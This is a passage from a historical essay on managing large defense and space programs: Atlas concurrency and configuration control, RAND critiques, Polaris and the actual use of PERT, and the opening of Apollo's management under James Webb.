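The aircraft companies objected strongly. They feared that Ramo-Wooldridge would learn their methods and then compete with them, so in February 1955 the Air Force barred the firm from making hardware. Contractors remained suspicious and were reluctant to share what they knew with the firm's missile division. In 1960 the Air Force set up a nonprofit company, the Aerospace Corporation, to do this kind of work with no products to sell.

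### From 38 approvals to one plan

Technical authority was of limited use while other offices controlled the money. In September 1955 Schriever showed his superiors that his plans needed 38 separate approvals or concurrences within the Air Force and the Defense Department. The Air Force appointed a committee under a budget official, Hyde Gillette, to recommend a faster process. Schriever later said that he and Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research, had "loaded" the committee with people who would come up with the right answers.

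The Gillette Procedures took effect that November. Under them, Schriever submitted one development plan a year, covering the budget, facilities, testing and personnel. Two special committees reviewed it, one in the Air Force and one under the Secretary of Defense, and other offices could no longer alter the program piece by piece. The supply command had opposed giving Schriever's group more independence. Earlier that year, its council had warned of "a little Air Force all by itself" on the West Coast.

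The average time to issue a contract for an industrial facility fell from 251 days before the change to 43 by 1958. This is some of the best evidence that a special organization saves time, because both figures are for the same kind of decision in the same program. But they measure only the time spent on paperwork, not the time needed to solve technical problems such as getting an engine to work.

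### What concurrency gained and cost

Companies prepared factories, launch bases and training courses while engineers were still designing the missile. Gardner summarized the policy as "We have to buy time with money." The practice dated from the war, but Schriever gave it the name "concurrency," partly because he had to explain it to Congress in peacetime.

Schriever also funded a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed. Atlas had a very thin steel skin that kept its shape only because of the pressure inside, and some advisers feared it would collapse in flight. Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020) quotes the historian Jacob Neufeld as saying this fear proved unfounded. Titan's more conventional structure also offered more room for growth.

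Von Neumann's committee had expected an operational missile to take six to eight years. The first three Atlas missiles went on combat alert in October 1959 (Air Force Magazine, 2009), a little over five years after Schriever took command. If the forecast was sound, the program saved about one to three years. Concurrency can't explain all of that saving, because Atlas also had top priority, quick approvals and engines that came largely from an earlier missile called Navaho.

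The missiles on alert were also not very useful. In October 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which operated them, told headquarters that over the past year it had had "zero probability" of launching an Atlas and hitting a target. The command had a motive to say this because it also wanted many more bombers, but its complaint shows that the missiles might not have been usable even after the official date.

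The OSD Historical Office's *Adapting to Flexible Response*, a Pentagon history, describes concurrency as a gamble on how the first tests turn out. Suppose that starting production early saves twelve months if the design passes its tests, but loses six months if it fails and the factory has to change its tools. If *p* is the chance of passing, the average saving in months is

12*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 6.

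This is positive whenever *p* is above one-third. At even odds the program saves three months on average, but half the time it also has to pay for rebuilding a factory. A government might reasonably accept that risk if it badly needs the weapon, but otherwise it should wait for the tests.

In the missile program, a fault in one component could affect factory tooling, finished missiles, ground equipment and crew training. Johnson describes companies throwing out tooling and the Air Force rebuilding missile bases.

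Informal management added to the confusion. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers often preferred to persuade contractors rather than send them formal instructions. The contractor would then change the design without anyone changing the contract. When procurement officers began to negotiate final terms, they found that the companies' work did not match the official record and that the program had no money to cover the difference. In June 1956 an investigating committee concluded that almost everyone had cared more about finishing quickly than about "observing regulations".

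### Why the missiles failed

The first two Atlas test flights, in mid-1957, ended in engine failures. Five of the eight flights in the first series failed, and the next two series had similar results. Butz recalls that at one point the program lost five Atlases in a row, about six months before the missile was due to enter service. In 1960 an Atlas and a Titan exploded in separate accidents in California, each destroying its test facilities. The Air Force told Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 percent reliable, but one of Schriever's deputies privately put the figure at 56 percent.

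High reliability is hard to reach because every major part has to work on the same flight. Ramo-Wooldridge wanted missiles to succeed on 90 percent of flights under ideal conditions, and calculated that each subsystem could therefore fail only 2 to 3 percent of the time. If four subsystems each work 97.5 percent of the time, all four work together about 90 percent of the time (0.975⁴). Engineers could not tell from test flights alone whether a subsystem was this reliable, so they had to find most faults on the ground. Even a subsystem that fails 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten flights without a failure (0.9¹⁰).

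Many of the faults appeared at interfaces. Some were simple, such as mismatched connectors or parts designed for different voltages. Vibration was harder to deal with, because a rocket engine could shake loose electrical connections anywhere in the missile. The engine builder and the electronics supplier could each meet their own specifications and still produce a missile that failed.

Engineers also discovered that some missiles on the launch pad did not match their drawings. In the rush to fix problems, launch crews, contractors and Air Force officers had made changes without recording them. Johnson traces some test failures to this mismatch, but not all. Of thirteen failures in the Atlas D series, the first to use the operational design, he attributes five to random faults in parts, four to personnel errors, two to engine problems and two to design flaws.

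Better records could not prevent random faults in parts, so the program also tested components until they broke, fired engines while holding the missile down, and collected failure reports in a central database. Any improvement in reliability is due partly to these measures and partly to configuration control.

### How configuration control works

Aircraft engineers already had a simpler rule, the design freeze. They stopped changing the design after a certain date so that the factory could build it, and any later change needed a formal request. Boeing had gone further on its own aircraft, with a board that made sure every affected department reviewed each change. The Air Force learned of this method when it hired Boeing to assemble and test Minuteman, a new solid-fuel missile. It established configuration control on Minuteman in the fall of 1959 and then extended it to the other missiles.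 The first Atlas under the new system flew in September 1960.

The process starts with a baseline, an approved set of drawings, specifications and procedures that describes exactly what everyone is building. Suppose a missile's baseline includes a fuel valve that sometimes sticks in the cold, and the manufacturer wants to replace it with one that has a stronger motor and weighs four kilograms more.

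The manufacturer submits a change request in which it identifies the part, explains the problem and estimates that new valves will cost $60,000 and take two weeks. Nobody may install them yet.

Next, every group whose work the valve might affect reviews the request. The structural engineers find that the existing bracket could crack under the extra weight. The electrical engineers find that the motor draws too much current for its cable, which another company makes. The extra four kilograms stay aboard until the engine shuts down, so the missile must either carry four kilograms less payload or have a slightly shorter range. The test engineers say their earlier results no longer apply, and factory staff point out that six finished missiles contain the old valve.

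| Work needed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New valves | $60,000 | 2 weeks |
| Stronger brackets | $20,000 | 1 week |
| Thicker cables | $30,000 | 2 weeks |
| Repeated tests | $90,000 | 3 weeks |
| Refitting six missiles | $90,000 | 2 weeks |

The total is $290,000, nearly five times the manufacturer's estimate. The companies can make the valves, brackets and cables at the same time, but the tests have to wait for the parts, and the refitting has to wait for the tests. The whole change therefore takes seven weeks instead of two.

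The board then decides. Suppose the old valve would destroy an average of one $2 million missile in every twenty flights. Spending $290,000 to prevent that is worthwhile. The board might still ask whether a small heater would solve the problem with less weight. Or it could put the new valve only in future missiles and use the six finished ones for ground training, which would save $90,000 and two weeks.

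If the board approves the change, engineers update the drawings, parts lists, test procedures and launch checklists, and officials amend the contracts. Inspectors check that the hardware matches the updated documents, which become the baseline for the next request.

The records also help engineers learn from failures. Suppose a technician had fitted the new valve on the launch pad without recording the change, and the missile crashed because the old cable overheated. The investigators would look at drawings that still showed the old valve, see that the cable could easily carry that valve's current, and probably blame something else. Each test flight uses up an expensive missile, and engineers learn much less from it if they don't know exactly what they launched.

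### A tool for managers

Engineers needed the procedure to keep their parts compatible, but managers soon saw that it could also control costs. Sometime between 1958 and 1960, people at Boeing or in the Minuteman office under Colonel Samuel Phillips began to require a cost and schedule estimate with every change request and rejected any that lacked one. Managers could then forecast what the program would cost and hold each group of engineers to its estimates. Phillips promoted the idea vigorously and later took it to NASA.

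By the early 1960s the military had also tied the board's decisions to contracts. The government paid for changes the board had approved, and contractors paid for any they made without approval. This addressed the problem of 1956, when companies had changed designs and nobody had agreed to pay.

In *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson argues that this bureaucratic procedure helped innovation, and he hopes his history will dispel the belief that systems management deadens research and development. A new machine isn't much use until its parts work together, and the procedure makes that happen sooner. Johnson calls the result "a bureaucracy for innovation". He says the missile and space organizations all learned that it was cheaper to pay more to ensure success than to fail.

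His strongest example is Minuteman, which met its cost and schedule targets and was much more reliable than the earlier missiles. But Minuteman's engineers also had an easier job in some respects. Solid fuel avoided the leaks, pumps and dangerous loading procedures that had troubled Atlas and Titan, and the engineers could learn from what had gone wrong on both. It is impossible to say how much of Minuteman's success came from the change board.

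Still, the argument seems right about development. Schriever's people had tried working with very little paperwork, and it left them with missiles that didn't match their drawings and contracts that didn't match the work. The argument is much weaker for research. A manager can fairly ask what a new valve will cost, but a scientist often can't say what a new idea will cost or how long it will take. A board that required an estimate for every proposal would reject a lot of good research.

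### The RAND economists' objection

Some economists at RAND thought the Air Force was already planning too much. Acquisition Talk's *Armen Alchian's radical proposal for military R&D* (2020) quotes a 1958 article in *Fortune* by Burton Klein, one of the two economists who had favored Mr. Skeptic. Klein complained that military research suffered from "too much direction and control", and wanted more competition and duplication. He and his colleagues preferred many small, cheap experimental programs to one highly specified program that relied on concurrency.

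Their evidence came mostly from aircraft. *Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958) examined many of the fighters and bombers developed since the war, along with most of the engines and all of the bombing and navigation systems. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) described six fighters in detail. Four ended up with different engines than planned, and three with different electronics. Engineers had to modify five of the six airframes extensively. Only one plane kept its planned components and role, and by then another fighter could do that job just as well.

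Klein contrasts developing a fighter with building a bridge, where engineers mostly apply what they already know. Fighter developers have to learn what is possible, so a detailed plan at the start rests on information that nobody has yet. If it costs $100 million to finish a system but only $15 or $20 million to find out whether it is promising, a manager should find out first. Testing an early model of a jet engine, for example, might cost $5 to $15 million and would predict the engine's performance much better than a design study could, although serious problems could still appear after the developer had spent $150 million.

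Klein also thinks that fixing the specifications early leads to worse machines. Engineers can usually build an engine with a specified combination of thrust and fuel consumption if they spend enough. But he believes that with the same effort and more freedom, they could have built one that was better in every important respect, though not with exactly the balance the planners wanted. He admits that he can't prove this to a skeptic.

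His data give some support to the claim that managers can learn early. In 22 aircraft and missile programs, cost estimates generally became more accurate as development went on, and early estimates were worst for the most ambitious projects. Nine of the twelve comparisons were in the direction he predicted, but only some were statistically significant. In a comment on the paper, the economist Frederic Scherer pointed out that a program has many unknowns, and managers learn about some much sooner than others.

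Klein's claims about management are less secure. He reports that in almost all the outstanding programs, the developers started with a loose definition of the system, tested rough hardware early and tried several approaches to the hard problems. But it may be easy to call a plan flexible once the program has succeeded. His group also began its study of private companies with highly successful ones, because they were more willing to share information, and this risks the selection problem Geddes described.

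Klein and Schriever differed mainly over when to commit. Schriever began production while major uncertainties remained, and Klein wanted to reduce them first. Their approaches also had much in common. Klein complained in *Fortune* that too many decision makers stood in the way of new ideas, and the Gillette Procedures removed dozens of approvals. Schriever paid for Titan as an alternative to Atlas. Klein used ballistic missiles as an example of cheap early learning, because engineers could test engines and guidance systems on the ground before risking a whole missile.

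Configuration control is compatible with either approach, because managers can choose when to set the baseline. If they set it while the design is still mostly guesswork, every new lesson becomes a change request and the board becomes the kind of obstacle Klein objected to. If they wait until early tests have shown what works, the same board protects what the engineers have learned. But managers can also wait too long. Acquisition Talk argues that some overlap between design and production is useful, because otherwise designers don't know what a factory can make in quantity.

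In December 1959 the Air Force's new secretary, Dudley Sharp, suggested extending concurrency to all weapon and support systems. RAND's *The mythography of military R&D* (1966) warned against this kind of generalizing from a few observations. One belief it questioned was that intensively managed concurrency delivers fully developed systems much sooner. Atlas illustrates the problem with that belief. It went on alert in 1959 but did not reach 90 percent reliability until the mid-1960s, as a satellite launcher. By then the Air Force was already replacing its liquid-fueled missiles with Minuteman.

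## Polaris and the Navy's Special Projects Office

The Navy developed Polaris while the Air Force was building Atlas and Minuteman, and the program made the scheduling technique PERT world-famous. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky later interviewed the people who had worked on Polaris and asked who had used PERT to run it. Each group said that it had not, and that another group must have.

### From Jupiter to Polaris

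In 1955 the Defense Department assigned the country's long-range ballistic missiles to the Air Force and the Army. The Navy could take part only by working with one of those services. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the new head of the Navy, arranged a joint project with the Army, and in November the Navy created the Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn to run its side of the project.

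The office's first job was to fit the Army's Jupiter missile onto ships. Jupiter weighed 110,000 pounds and burned its fuel with liquid oxygen, which takes a long time to load and boils away in storage. Raborn wanted a solid-fuel missile that was always ready to fire, "like a cartridge in a gun". But according to Watson's *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*, nobody could yet make solid-fuel motors large and powerful enough. The first solid-fuel design, from Lockheed and Aerojet-General, weighed 162,000 pounds.

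The solution came from outside the office, at a study of antisubmarine warfare in Massachusetts in the summer of 1956, where Raborn's people learned that much smaller nuclear warheads would soon be possible. A smaller missile could carry a lighter warhead, and the Polaris design weighed only 28,000 pounds, so one submarine could carry sixteen. In December the Secretary of Defense allowed the Navy to drop Jupiter and concentrate on Polaris.

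The Navy planned to have an interim missile at sea by January 1963. It would have a range of 1,200 nautical miles, and the submarine would have to surface to fire it. A full version, which would have a range of 1,500 miles and could be fired underwater, would follow in 1965. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the government gave Polaris the highest national priority and moved both dates forward. The submarine *George Washington* fired two missiles in July 1960 and left on its first patrol on November 15.

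*Fleet Ballistic Missile Program Offers Lessons for Successful Programs* (1990), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, puts this three years ahead of the original schedule. The figure depends on which schedule one uses. The missile on patrol was the interim, shorter-range version, and it beat its 1963 date by a little over two years. But the engineers had modified it to fire from underwater, a capability the original plan had left for the later version. Either way, the Navy had a working weapon less than four years after committing to Polaris.

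### What Raborn controlled

The Navy gave the Special Projects Office responsibility for the whole system, including the missiles, submarines, training and maintenance. Raborn could use any Navy resources he needed. Other organizations supplied the submarines' reactors and the nuclear warheads.

The office had two main divisions. The Technical Division oversaw the contractors who designed and built the hardware, and the Plans and Programs Division handled resources, planned ahead and evaluated progress. Captain Levering Smith, one of the Navy's leading experts on solid fuel, arrived in May 1956 to run the propulsion branch and was technical director by July 1957. A study group that became the permanent Steering Task Group worked out the trade-offs between the parts of the weapon and had to choose the weapon's main parameters by March 1957.

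Schriever had hired Ramo-Wooldridge to do this kind of work for the Air Force. Raborn instead recruited many of the best engineers from the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, so the people who gave contractors technical direction worked for the Navy. They were few compared with the industry they supervised. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation*, a student paper (Chao 2026), cites an estimate of 250 prime contractors and 9,000 subcontractors by 1961. Even in 1990, when the office was looking after several generations of missiles, it had only about 500 people at headquarters.

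Smith directed the engineering, which left Raborn free to deal with people outside the program. The program needed him to do this because much of the Navy didn't want Polaris. *Building Polaris* (Spinardi, 2009) describes a briefing where none of the senior officers were enthusiastic and most expected Polaris to drain the Navy's budget and fail. Raborn put his headquarters in Washington and described his job as "Get the money, and keep other people off our program managers' backs".

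### How PERT works

The office already had a system for tracking progress. Staff updated charts in a Management Center every week, and Raborn attended briefings based on them. The charts showed milestones, with summaries such as "good shape" or "minor weakness". The Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) lists several faults. Some milestones used words like "evaluate", so nobody could say exactly when a contractor had reached them. The charts also didn't show which tasks depended on which. A minor task could slip while its subsystem stayed in "good shape", and nobody would notice that the slip would delay something important.

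In January 1958 a team from the office, Lockheed and the consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton began work on a replacement, which became PERT. Planners using PERT first draw a network of the project, which shows every event that has to happen and the tasks that lead from one event to the next. Then they ask the engineers responsible for each task for three estimates of how long it will take: an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. From these they calculate

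expected time = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

standard deviation = (*b* − *a*)/6.

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the time is. Dividing by six treats the range from optimistic to pessimistic as about six standard deviations wide. If an engineer estimates an optimistic time of 4 weeks, a most likely time of 6 and a pessimistic time of 14, the expected time is (4 + 24 + 14)/6 = 7 weeks and the standard deviation is 10/6, or about 1.7 weeks. The expected time is longer than the most likely time because the pessimistic estimate is eight weeks above the most likely time, while the optimistic estimate is only two weeks below it.

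Suppose a flight test needs a motor and a guidance unit. One company must design and then build the motor, while another makes the guidance unit.

| Task | Estimates (weeks) | Expected time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the motor | 4, 6, 14 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Build the motor | 5, 8, 11 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Make the guidance unit | 7, 10, 19 | 11 | 2.0 |

The motor should take 15 weeks and the guidance unit 11, so the test can happen in week 15. The motor is on the critical path, which is the longest path through the network, so any delay to it will delay the test. The guidance unit has four weeks of slack, so it can finish up to four weeks late without delaying the test. A manager with spare engineers should therefore assign them to the motor.

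PERT also gives the probability of meeting a date. If tasks are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up along a path. For the motor's two tasks, the sum is 2.8 + 1.0 = 3.8, so the standard deviation of their total time is the square root of 3.8, or about 1.9 weeks. If the total time roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the motor has about an 85 percent chance of being ready by week 17.

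A person could do these sums by hand for three tasks, but the PERT team expected the full Polaris network to have as many as 5,000 events, so it designed the method for a computer.

### Why PERT is too optimistic

Suppose the guidance unit is also expected to take 15 weeks, with the same uncertainty as the motor. Each then has an even chance of being ready by week 15. The flight test needs both, so if their completion times are independent, the chance that both are ready on time is ½ × ½, or one in four. PERT would still give the test an even chance. On average, the test will happen about a week later than the PERT estimate.

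The error arises because, where several paths meet, PERT uses only the one with the longest expected time. In the office's own example, one path to an event takes 58 weeks and another takes 85, so PERT uses 85. This does no harm with a gap of 27 weeks, because the shorter path will almost never finish last, but it matters when the paths are about equally long. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes an actual project of this kind, in which a manager using PERT would have concluded that the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.

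The error grows as more paths meet. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging lines of work. If each had a 99 percent chance of being on time and all were independent, the chance that all would be on time was 56 percent. The error is smaller if the same thing tends to delay several paths at once. Planners can correct it by simulating the project thousands of times, with a random duration for each task, and counting how often it finishes on time.

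PERT's designers admitted that even a perfect calculation would depend on the engineers' estimates. They also admitted that research was harder to schedule than production, because its results are unpredictable and there is little past experience to go on. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) complain that more than fifty years later, project managers still had no easy-to-use scheduling system with properly calibrated and validated probabilities.

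PERT also dealt only with time. The team had found no satisfactory way to weigh time against money and performance, so Raborn could not use PERT to decide whether to accept 300 miles less range to get the missile sooner.

### Who used it

Sapolsky interviewed people at the contractors and in the Navy, and Laufer and Russell quote the results at length. None of the contractors' executives said they had used data from the original PERT system, but many thought the office's technical officers had. The technical officers denied it and pointed to the program evaluators. Staff in Plans and Programs, the evaluation division, thought the Navy's representatives at the contractors' plants used the reports. The plant representatives said it must have been someone else.

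Interviews like these can be unreliable, because people forget and an engineer on a famous program may prefer to credit good engineering rather than a chart. But a desire for credit doesn't obviously explain why an engineer would think that another group relied on PERT, and it seems unlikely that all four groups were wrong about their own use of it.

PERT also came too late to influence the decisions that made Polaris possible. The Navy had chosen solid fuel, a small warhead and a submarine before the PERT team existed. By July 1958, 28 months before the first patrol, the team had tried its method only on the missile and its propulsion, partly with estimates that the contractors' managers had not confirmed. PERT might still have saved time in the months that remained.

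Smith seems to have agreed. Kershner, who advised him part-time from 1957, reports that Smith said people generally exaggerated PERT's role in the program's success. Sapolsky went further in a later summary of his findings, writing that PERT had nothing directly to do with the program's technical success. He added that the office's technical managers stopped resisting PERT once they realized that Raborn wanted "the facade, not the substance of adoption".

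The Special Projects Office (1965) was still ordering its staff to learn PERT and its branch heads to send the instructions to their contractors. This is evidence that PERT was official policy, but it doesn't show whether anyone used it to make decisions.

### Management methods as protection

Sapolsky argues that the office promoted PERT so hard, even though few people used it, because it kept outsiders away. Auditors, budget officials and members of Congress could have slowed Polaris by asking for reviews and justifications. They had less reason to interfere with an office that appeared to have the most modern management in the world.

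The Navy publicized PERT heavily. Raborn's office called it "the first management tool of the nuclear and computer age". Ten months before the first Polaris patrol, *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (1960), an article in the Navy magazine *All Hands*, credited PERT with the program's speed. The historian Peter Morris, whom Laufer and Russell also quote, found that PERT got almost as much press coverage as the first Polaris launch, and that by 1964 there were nearly a thousand books and articles about it. He thinks the Navy deliberately oversold PERT to hold off Congress and other critics.

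At a 1962 hearing quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The myth of PERT*, Representative Chet Holifield complained about weapons programs that spent hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone found they had started on the wrong path. He thought PERT seemed "very sound in concept" and promised to look at it closely. David Bell, the government's budget director, also liked it but warned that there was "no magic in it", since it was a way of planning rather than of making decisions.

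Sapolsky treats PERT as one of four strategies that protected the program. Pryce (2011), in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, gives his definitions.

*Differentiation* means presenting a program as distinct from its competitors, so that it has its own claim to resources. Polaris competed with several land-based missiles. Its supporters could argue that a submarine was very hard for an enemy to find, and that Polaris, unlike the other medium-range missiles, didn't need bases in foreign countries.

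*Co-optation* means bringing possible opponents or critics into an organization so that they have a stake in its success. Raborn's use of outside reviewers may have had this effect. In 1956 he asked for an independent technical review, and scientists from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University led it. By October 1957 the laboratory had a contract to work on Polaris. Watson, however, attributes the contract to the laboratory's experience with missiles on ships.

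*Moderation* means giving up short-term gains to build long-term support. For example, an office with top priority could take every good engineer in the Navy, but this would antagonize the bureaus that lost them, and the office might need those bureaus' help later.

*Managerial innovation* means introducing techniques that make an organization look uniquely competent, so that outsiders leave it alone. PERT and the Management Center are both examples. Sapolsky concludes that they gave the office an effective management system, but that "it mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed," only that certain people believed in them for long enough.

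Polaris shows that a leader with real authority also has to work to keep it. The Navy gave Raborn broad powers in 1955, but he had to defend them every year against people who could cut his budget or add layers of review. Secrecy protected Groves, and the Gillette Procedures protected Schriever. Raborn had to work in public, but a reputation for brilliant management gave him similar protection.

### What else explains the success

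According to Pryce, Sapolsky attributes Polaris's success to the country's perceived need for the weapon, the competence of the Special Projects Office, and a technical strategy that did not depend on a fundamental technical advance. The claim about technical strategy is surprising because GAO lists three parts of Polaris that needed major breakthroughs: the solid fuel, the small warhead, and the navigation and guidance equipment.

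Both accounts may be right, because the office did not have to make all the breakthroughs itself or wait for all of them. People outside the office predicted smaller warheads, and another company, Atlantic Research, discovered in January 1956 that powdered aluminum made solid fuel much more powerful. When a goal still looked too hard, the office lowered it. In July 1957 the outside reviewers reported that the 1,200-mile missile was on track but that the 1,500-mile version needed a better fuel than any that existed. The office put the shorter-range missile to sea first and kept working on the longer-range one.

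Competition between contractors helped with the longer-range missile. Aerojet had the original contract for the motors, but the reviewers were so worried about the new fuel that they recommended a competing line of research, which the Hercules Powder Company took up. Lockheed planned to steer the missile with a metal ring that swung into the exhaust, but the ring cracked and jammed in the hotter gas from the new fuels. Kershner and a colleague at the Applied Physics Laboratory invented a rotating nozzle to replace it. In early 1959 the office adopted the Hercules upper stage with this nozzle, and in November 1960 the new missile flew more than 1,400 miles. To avoid too many changes at once, the engineers kept the old first stage and made it thirty inches longer.

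These decisions depended on people in the office who could judge a motor for themselves, and the office kept such people for a long time. GAO found that the office's first six directors served for six years on average, compared with 27 months for other defense program managers, and that four of the six had previously been its technical director.

GAO's study is useful because it compared three successful weapons programs, including Polaris and its successors, with three less successful ones, rather than looking only at successes. The successful programs generally had stable funding, experienced staff who stayed, and technical expertise in the program office. People in the less successful programs were also less open about problems as they came up. But six programs are very few, and it is unclear whether these traits caused success or resulted from it. Congress is more likely to keep funding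 a program that is going well, and good engineers are more likely to stay on it.

Polaris also had a great deal of money. According to GAO, the office's problem after Sputnik was spending money wisely rather than getting it. Raborn's political skill must have helped secure the funding, but so did Sputnik, which had nothing to do with how the office was managed.

Laufer and Russell quote Andrew Davies and Michael Hobday, who attribute Polaris's success to "inspired leadership, good management and a shared spirit of commitment". They also quote Russell Stout, who criticizes the usual argument that PERT must have helped because Polaris used it and succeeded. His criticism applies just as well to inspired leadership, since plenty of failed programs have had committed people and an inspiring leader.

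### The case for PERT

In a recent defense of PERT, Chao argues that it made the schedule visible to everyone, got contractors and the Navy to discuss problems at regular reviews, and gave them a common language for uncertainty, so that engineers could give a range of dates instead of pretending to know the exact one. She also cites a reported saving of 20 to 25 percent in development time compared with earlier expectations.

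The saving is weak evidence for PERT, since Polaris also got top priority and a less demanding first missile. Some of the other benefits existed before PERT. Chao gives "good shape" and "minor weakness" as examples of the standard language of PERT meetings, but the PERT team had found those phrases in the existing system and listed them as a fault. The weekly briefings had also started before PERT. Still, her main argument is plausible. Planners can't draw a network without asking each contractor what it needs and from whom, and they may find a missing test or an impossible deadline before the computer has calculated anything.

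Kershner thinks PERT is useful to the extent that it makes people plan in detail, but that it can't detect a bad plan and may help keep everyone on it. He also suspects that such tools do harm in two ways. People who had to go through the facts to write a progress report might notice a forgotten test, and an engineer given eight weeks for a job will take eight weeks, even if an afternoon would be enough.

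Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, takes a position between Sapolsky and PERT's defenders. He accepts that PERT never played the role in Polaris that people generally claim, and he criticizes project management researchers for ignoring this for forty years. But he suggests that planning techniques can be useful even when nobody manages by their numbers. They can give groups with different concerns something to coordinate around, as when a motor company and a guidance company argue over the same chart. They can also win legitimacy and trust from outsiders, and help people see an uncertain future as predictable enough to act on.

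This seems more convincing than Sapolsky's later description of such techniques as "near useless", since winning trust was very useful to Polaris. A technique can therefore contribute to a success without doing what its inventors claimed, in which case copying it may not help. A manager who adopts PERT gets the charts and the paperwork, but not Smith's engineers, the competing motor or the freedom to settle for a shorter range. Organizations copied PERT anyway, and planners even applied network methods to cancer research. The history also complicates Lenfle and Loch's thesis that project management moved from flexibility to control, because the most famous control system of the 1950s may have been largely for show.

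Another problem with using management methods as protection is that they can protect a bad program just as well as a good one. Raborn's reputation kept outsiders away from Polaris, which happened to be well run, but Congress could not have told that from the charts that helped protect it.

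## Apollo under James Webb, George Mueller and Samuel Phillips

NASA divided the leadership of Apollo much as Polaris had been divided between Raborn, who dealt with outsiders, and Smith, who directed the engineering. James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, secured money and political support and kept other agencies from taking over parts of the program. George Mueller and Samuel Phillips ran the technical work. Mueller became head of human spaceflight in September 1963, and Phillips, who had run the Air Force's Minuteman office, joined him in 1964 as director of the Apollo program.

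Webb, Mueller and Phillips had far more people to direct than Raborn did. Johnson writes that Apollo "purportedly" cost more than $19 billion through the first landing and involved 300,000 people working for 20,000 contractors and 200 universities. Lambright gives higher figures, $24 billion and 400,000 people, partly because his headcount includes government staff and is from the busiest period. Webb liked to point out that 90 to 95 percent of the work took place outside the government, so managing Apollo mostly meant managing companies.

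### How Webb kept the program alive

Webb was a lawyer who had been President Truman's budget director. He expected the enthusiasm that followed Kennedy's announcement to fade, so he acted quickly. Before the end of 1961, NASA awarded contracts for the three stages of the Moon rocket to Boeing, North American and Douglas, for the spacecraft to North American, and for its guidance system to MIT. NASA also put its new center for human spaceflight near Houston, the home of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget.

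Lambright thinks all these choices were defensible on technical grounds, but they also gave legislators in many regions a reason to support Apollo. Webb's university program worked similarly. Critics complained that NASA was taking scientists and engineers away from other important work, so the program funded doctoral fellowships to train more. The fellowships also tied potential critics in the universities to the space program, which Sapolsky would have called co-optation.

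Webb ran NASA with Hugh Dryden and Robert Seamans. Dryden, a physicist who had led NASA's predecessor agency, handled science and international work. Seamans, an engineer with experience in universities and industry, was the general manager. Webb concentrated on the president and Congress but brought the other two into the most important decisions. Presenting a united front with them helped his credibility among NASA's engineers.

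Webb also defended NASA's right to make its own technical decisions. In 1962 the agency chose lunar orbit rendezvous, in which the main spacecraft stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander goes down and comes back. This saved a lot of weight. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought it too risky, but Kennedy backed Webb. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted control of Gemini, the two-man program in which astronauts practiced joining spacecraft in orbit, Webb kept it at NASA by agreeing to carry some military experiments.

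In 1962 Brainerd Holmes, Mueller's predecessor, thought Apollo was falling behind and asked Webb to get extra money from Congress. Webb refused, because he wanted Congress to believe that NASA's budget requests were accurate the first time. He also refused to take the money from other NASA programs. Holmes complained to the press, Kennedy again sided with Webb, and Holmes soon left. Holmes may have been right about the schedule, since Mueller also concluded that NASA could not meet the deadline under the existing plan. But Mueller responded by cutting the number of test flights.

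He had little choice, because Webb could not get all the money NASA asked for. In 1963 Kennedy suggested that the Americans and Soviets might cooperate in space, and critics in Congress used this to attack the budget. Webb and Thomas got an increase, though much less than NASA had requested. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), a history of the rockets, puts the original request at $5.75 billion. After Kennedy's assassination, an influential senator told President Johnson that he would vote against the president's tax bill unless NASA's spending stayed below $5 billion.

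### The centers before Mueller

Three NASA centers divided the work on Apollo. Houston was responsible for the spacecraft and astronauts, the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama for the rockets, and a center in Florida for the launches. Each had its own way of working. According to American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes*, this independence had some advantages early on. Because Apollo was built in separate modules, the centers could work on their own most pressing problems without coordinating every day.

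But headquarters had too few technical staff to judge what the centers told it, so Webb and Holmes hired outside firms, including General Electric and a small company called Bellcomm. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* reports that many engineers in Houston saw these firms' representatives as "Headquarters spies". Bellcomm's people sometimes gave headquarters out-of-date information, which the centers then had to spend time correcting.

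Marshall had the strongest traditions of its own. Its director, Wernher von Braun, had led Germany's V-2 missile program during the war, and many of his senior engineers had worked with him since then. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* describes nine laboratories of several hundred people each, whose chiefs settled most technical questions by consensus with von Braun. The office that managed the Saturn rockets had only 154 people in the spring of 1963 and depended on the laboratories for most of its expertise.

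This arrangement had strengths. Von Braun required one-page weekly notes from people two levels below him, so, as Johnson points out, the managers in between could not edit the news. He wrote questions and comments all over the notes and circulated the whole set, so everyone could see what the other laboratories were struggling with. The arrangement worked well for the lower stages of the early Saturn rockets, which Marshall built itself. The Saturn V, the three-stage rocket for the Moon landing, was too big for it. Three companies built the stages, and their engineers could not all attend von Braun's meetings.

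Von Braun had already begun to change this before Mueller arrived. In 1962 he told the laboratory chiefs that their job was now to support the project offices, a change that one colleague remembered as "painful" for von Braun. A larger reorganization took effect on September 1, 1963, two days before Mueller started work. It put the offices managing contractors on an equal footing with the laboratories. Mueller then pushed these changes much further.

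### Matching offices and Air Force officers

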